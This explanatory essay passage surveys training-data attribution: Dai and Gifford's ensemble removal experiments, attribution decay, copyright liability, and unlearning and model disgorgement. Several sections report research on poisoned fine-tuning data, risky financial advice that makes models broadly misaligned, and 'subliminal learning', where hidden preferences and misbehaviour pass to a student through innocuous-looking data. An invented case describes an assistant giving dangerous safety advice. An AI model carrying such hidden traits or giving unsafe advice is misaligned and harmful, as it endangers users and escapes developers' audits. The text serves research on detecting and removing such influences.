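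At each step of removing noise, a diffusion model predicts what the clean image looks like. Dai and Gifford trained an ensemble of diffusion models on different but overlapping parts of the data and averaged their predictions at every step. To remove a unit of training data, they switched off every model that had trained on it and averaged the rest, so none of the unit's influence was left. They then generated the image again from the same random noise.

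They assigned the data so that removing one unit never removes another. With four components, for example, each unit trains two of them, and no two units train the same pair. If one artist's work trained components 1 and 2 and another's trained 1 and 3, switching off 1 and 2 removes the first artist completely, but component 3 still carries the influence of the other. Four components have six possible pairs, so they can handle six units. With $n$ components the maximum is

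$$\binom{n}{\lceil n/2\rceil}$$

which grows very quickly. Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, an earlier paper on the method, mostly used 22 components, enough for 705,432 units.

### Influence shrinks as the data grows

For the 2026 study, Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections, which included handwritten digits, faces and artworks. For each generated image they produced every alternative, one for each unit they could leave out, and measured how far the most different alternative was from the original. They call this distance the counterfactual radius:

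$$R(y)=\max_i\, d(y,\,y_i)$$

Here $y$ is the original image, $y_i$ is the image generated without unit $i$, and $d$ measures the difference between two images. A small radius means no single unit mattered much.

The average radius fell as the training sets grew, a decline Dai and Gifford call attribution decay. It roughly followed a power law, so each tenfold increase in data shrank the radius by about the same factor. Training-set size accounted for 85 per cent of the variation when they compared images pixel by pixel, and for 59 per cent when they used a model that compares content.

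The paper shows an image from a generator trained on public-domain works by 744 artists, beside the 744 images the generator would have produced with each artist left out in turn. The radius was also much smaller for the larger of the two generators that treated artists as units, but this is weaker evidence than the rest because the two differed in more than size. One had trained on 1,336 artworks and the other on 50,000 from a different collection.

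One image is also a smaller share of a larger training set. To test whether this explained the decline in radius, Dai and Gifford divided digit sets of every size into 96 units, so that each removal took out about the same share of the data. The radius still fell as the sets grew from 256 to 8,192 images. It also fell in generators that follow text prompts, and when training used every image the same number of times.

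The researchers checked the method by training 1,282 ordinary generators from scratch. For a set of 256 digit images and another of 1,024, they trained one generator on the full set and then one for each image, with that image left out. The radius was again smaller for the larger set, so the decline isn't a side effect of switching components off. But the larger set had only 1,024 small pictures of digits, while commercial generators train on up to about a billion images.

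Very few images were completely independent of every unit. Dai and Gifford trained one ensemble on digits with only black and white pixels, so that two images could match exactly. Of 3,731 generated digits, 14 (about 0.4 per cent) stayed identical whichever unit they removed. Each of the others changed by at least one pixel in at least one removal. Calling one of these others unattributable therefore means that no removal changed it by more than some threshold, which someone has to choose.

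### When the closest match is the wrong source

An artist who sees a generated picture that looks like one of their own may assume that their picture was its source. Dai and Gifford tested this kind of attribution by finding the training image most similar to a generated one, removing its unit and generating again. If the new image still resembled the removed one more than any other, they counted the match as false. Switching components off can also change the closest match by accident, so they corrected for that:

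$$\text{false attribution rate}=\frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

Here $p_1$ is how often the match remains after removing the matching unit, and $p_2$ is how often it remains after removing a random one. If the match remained in 60 of 100 cases after the first kind of removal and in 80 of 100 after the second, the rate would be 60/80, or 75 per cent.

The paper plots the rates but doesn't give the numbers. They rose almost without interruption as the training sets grew, in two series of 62 ensembles each, for digits and for pictures of clothing. In one example, an image from the generator trained on 1,336 artworks looked most like *Man in Prayer*, a fifteenth-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden, and it changed considerably without Campin's works in the training data. An image from the generator trained on 50,000 artworks looked most like a landscape by Thomas Jones, but it hardly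 changed without Jones's paintings.

Even with little data, a training image's resemblance to a generated image was a weak guide to its influence. In the 2024 paper, Dai and Gifford used sets of only 384 images. For each generated image, they listed the eight training images that looked most like it and the eight whose removal changed it most. The two lists had at least one image in common in 272 of 1,024 cases for ensembles and in 283 for retrained models, compared with about 159 expected by chance.

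### What an unchanged output proves

Dai argues in MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) that if removing a piece of data doesn't change the output, that piece didn't affect it. If this is true of every piece, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any one of them.

A document can contribute to what a model learned even if removing it would change nothing. The model learned the fact only from the 50 documents, but any ten of them would have been enough. Removing one would therefore have no more effect on whether the model learned the fact than removing a soup recipe, so the removal test can't distinguish a redundant contributor from an irrelevant document. A better test is whether the document is a necessary part of some group that would have been enough to teach the fact. Each of the 50 passes, because it and any nine others would teach the fact but those nine alone would not.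 The soup recipe fails because no such group needs it.

Dai and Gifford accept much of this. They say that their results concern single units and don't rule out attribution to larger groups, and they suspect that attribution decays because large training sets repeat the same features many times. If they are right, removing duplicates from the data could make outputs easier to attribute. Other researchers trace whole groups, such as an artistic style in *GUDA*. Dai and Gifford also note that researchers usually test attribution methods by removing many influential examples at once, so a method can pass even when no single example matters.

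Two sets of training data can also produce an effect only in combination. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that harmful examples with little effect on their own could have a strong effect once harmless, contrasting examples were added. Removing either set then removes the effect, so leave-one-out attributes the whole effect to each set and counts it twice, whereas it doesn't count the effect of the 50 documents at all.

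The effect of removing data also depends on what replaces it. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied traits, including confusion about the date, that Google's Gemini had picked up from answers written by another model. For some small sets of prompts, dropping the prompts did not remove the trait, but having a different model answer them did. The original answers may have contributed to a trait that Gemini also learned from the remaining data. Or the new answers may have trained the model out of the trait, in which case the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of the original answers.

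Memorised images are an exception to attribution decay. Dai and Gifford cite earlier work in which commercial generators trained on about a billion images produced near-copies of training images about once in a million outputs. The leave-one-out test could still miss the source of some of these copies. If a famous photograph appears in the training data under 100 file names, removing one file leaves 99, and a near-perfect copy would seem to have no source. Investigators would have to treat all 100 files as one unit.

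How well the ensembles represent ordinary generators is also uncertain. Their images scored similarly on a standard quality measure, usually within a factor of two. But for any given image, each ensemble includes components that were not trained on it, which probably makes the ensemble less likely to copy that image than a single model trained on everything. If so, results from the ensembles understate how often an ordinary generator's output depends on one source.

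### Influence and liability

Dai and Gifford suggest that being unable to attribute an output to particular training images appears to refute "access", which a copyright owner must show to prove copying. This is doubtful, since access ordinarily means the opportunity to copy a work, and a company that put an image in its training set had that opportunity whether or not the image changed a particular output. James Grimmelmann, a law professor quoted by MIT, concludes more modestly that courts could have used working attribution to tell whether a resemblance came from copying or coincidence, and that they will need other ways to find out if attribution fails.

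Liability for an output is also separate from liability for training. In *'Attribution decay' complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, Yavuz (2026) points out that a company could still be liable for how it trained a model even if it showed that nobody's work had affected a given picture. Dai finds it ironic that, if training is infringement, "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is". Dai also told Yavuz that the result does not simply excuse AI companies, because there would be no model without artists' work.

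A document can also have a large influence without creating any liability. Its owner may have licensed it, or the model may have learned only a fact from it, which copyright doesn't protect.

Which set of training data matters depends on who is asking. An artist's claim to have caused an output depends on the effect of the pictures that artist owns. The developer in the invented case chose all 40 documents with bad safety advice, so it can't excuse itself by showing that the model would have given the dangerous instruction even if any one of them had been removed.

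An unattributable output may not be typical of the system. Dai and Gifford describe how a company could keep generating images until one has a small enough radius. Gifford thinks companies should use such methods to show that they aren't copying individual people or works. An investigator who receives images chosen this way learns little about the ones the company discarded.

### Does the same happen with text?

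MIT calls it an open question whether attribution also decays in large language models. Dai and Gifford think it probably does, because the repetition is in the data rather than the type of model. The Wikipedia model that Sindlinger and colleagues trained without the relevant sentences still learned most of the facts, which is evidence of redundancy in text.

Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, looked at behaviour instead of facts. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 on 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours, such as telling upset users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they ranked the examples with several attribution methods, removed the top 10 or 25 per cent and trained again. This mostly worked no better than removing random examples, except when the behaviour was refusing harmful requests. Fewer than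 0.2 per cent of the examples combined the word "valid" with "feeling" or "concern", yet removing the top 10 per cent did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often.

The rankings may have been wrong, so these results alone don't prove that the behaviours were overdetermined. In another experiment, which did not depend on any ranking, Rosser and Lee trained the model only on coding problems. Most of the behaviours still appeared, some more weakly, though refusals did not increase. They suspect that earlier training had already taught most of these behaviours and that almost any fine-tuning as an assistant brings them out. If so, the documents responsible weren't in the data they searched.

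Removal worked much better when the researchers planted an obvious source. They mixed 6,000 harmless conversations with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, a kind of training data that makes a model misbehave more generally. Then, for each method, they removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest.

| How they chose the examples to remove | Share that were harmful | Misaligned answers after retraining |
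|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.72% |
| At random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Comparing activations | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Classifier trained on activations | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Language model reading each example | 97.3% | 0% |
| Known labels | 100% | 0% |

EK-FAC removed more of the harmful examples than comparing activations did, but it reduced the misbehaviour much less, so the result depends on more than the number of harmful examples removed. The simplest method worked best, but it requires the harm to be visible in the text.

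### Traits that no reader can see

Sometimes a model picks up a trait from data that shows no sign of it, which researchers call subliminal learning. In an Anthropic demonstration, researchers gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers then expressed that preference more often. The same happened with other animals, trees and misaligned behaviour, and when the teacher wrote code or reasoning instead of numbers.

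*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* proposes an explanation based on two open models. The instruction to love owls has nearly the same effect on the teacher as adding one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its activations. When the student trains on the teacher's output, it learns to add a similar vector to its own activations.

Training data can change a model's preferences even when no teacher model produced it. In a preliminary note, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on lists of random numbers and used influence estimates to decide which numbers the models should not learn from. This changed which animal the models called their favourite. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between runs of the same recipe with a different seed or data order. An investigator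 therefore could not tell what the numbers would teach by inspecting them alone, and would also need the model and possibly the particular run.

*GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) tested whether gradients can reveal such a trait. It used Phantom Transfer, a collection of answers written by teacher models with hidden preferences. Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary of the study, gives the details. The teachers favoured Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin or the United Kingdom while answering ordinary questions, and a filter removed open references to what they favoured. Each of the 4,000 answers was paired with one from a teacher without the preference. The teacher and the student were both copies of Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters.

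The study's gradient method, GradDiff, produced the labels "US politics", "devotional language", "Soviet history" and "British spelling" without any information about what to look for. These are themes rather than names, but they would help an investigator look in the right area. A similar method based on activations produced labels that were less clearly related. A reader could count British spellings, so at least one of the preferences may have left a visible trace.

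The study also tried to remove a known preference by replacing 1 per cent of the affected answers with their clean versions. The table gives Barlark's figures for how often the student then mentioned the favoured subject.

| How the study chose the answers to replace | Rate of mentions |
|---|---|
| Nothing replaced | 63% |
| At random | 61% |
| Language model reading each answer | 54% |
| MAGIC | 37% |
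| SwapMagic, a new method that plans for the replacement | 31% |

Reading the text helped little here, while MAGIC, which follows the whole training run, helped a great deal. But an inquiry would rarely have a clean version of every suspicious document. The researchers describe Phantom Transfer as an unrealistically favourable test, and their first attempts in more realistic settings failed. In the invented case, a search of the training data for bad safety advice could therefore find nothing, even if that data had made the model more likely to give such advice.

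### Models built for exact removal

Because Dai and Gifford had planned for removal before training, they could remove data exactly. A simpler design divides the data into separate parts, called shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models' predictions to answer a question. To remove a document, the developer deletes or retrains only the model trained on it. Achille, Kearns and colleagues (2024) note in *AI model disgorgement* that every question has to go through every model, the models take up more storage, and each has learned from less data, so the combined system may be less accurate.

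Suppose the invented developer had used 100 shards, each with its own 8-billion-parameter model. Training would have taken the same 13,300 GPU-hours in total, because each model would have read only a hundredth of the text. But every answer would need 100 times as much computing. If the 40 documents with bad safety advice were scattered at random, they would have landed in about

$$100\times(1-0.99^{40})\approx33$$

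shards. Retraining those would take about 4,400 GPU-hours, compared with 7,850 to repeat the original run from step 41,000. If the developer had sorted documents by source and all 40 came from one website, retraining a single shard would take 133.

Overlapping components would work poorly for this inquiry. To give each of 400 million documents its own combination, the developer would need 32 components, each trained on half the data, which takes 16 times the original computing. Removing one document would mean switching off the 16 components trained on it, leaving 16. Removing two would leave about eight, and removing five would leave about one. Removing all 40 would almost certainly leave none. The design works very well for testing single documents, but it can test a group only if the developer treated that group as a single unit before training.

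Achille and colleagues describe a compromise in which the developer first trains a model on data that nobody is likely to object to, then trains small add-on modules on the rest. Removing questionable data from the modules is quick, and one version requires no retraining, though it is somewhat less accurate. But the modules don't help if the objectionable documents are in the data that everyone thought was safe.

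### Removing the data or destroying the model

In law, disgorgement means giving up the gains from wrongdoing, and regulators have applied the idea to models. In a 2021 settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, to delete facial-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. Such an order rests on how the company obtained or used the data, so nobody has to prove that a particular photo influenced a particular result, and attribution decay is no defence.

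Achille and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any method that reduces or eliminates the effects of improperly used data on a model. Retraining without the data is the most certain method, but it takes the most computing, and the new model may behave differently enough to disrupt systems that depended on the old one. Restarting from a saved training state takes less computing, especially if the developer trained on the riskiest data last. Approximate unlearning also takes less computing, but some of the data's influence may remain.

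A regulator can't confirm the removal just by questioning the model. Achille and colleagues point out that a model which has forgotten an example should behave like one that never saw it, which may still mean answering correctly. If a developer completely removed the influence of one of the 50 documents, the model would still know the fact. The developer could also leave that influence in place and train the model to avoid the subject. To distinguish real removal from avoidance, the regulator would need the training records and a way to replay them.

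Deleting a model also doesn't undo what other models have learned from it. If the invented developer had trained a successor on the assistant's answers, the successor could have picked up the assistant's tendency to give unsafe advice, even if those answers contained no unsafe advice.
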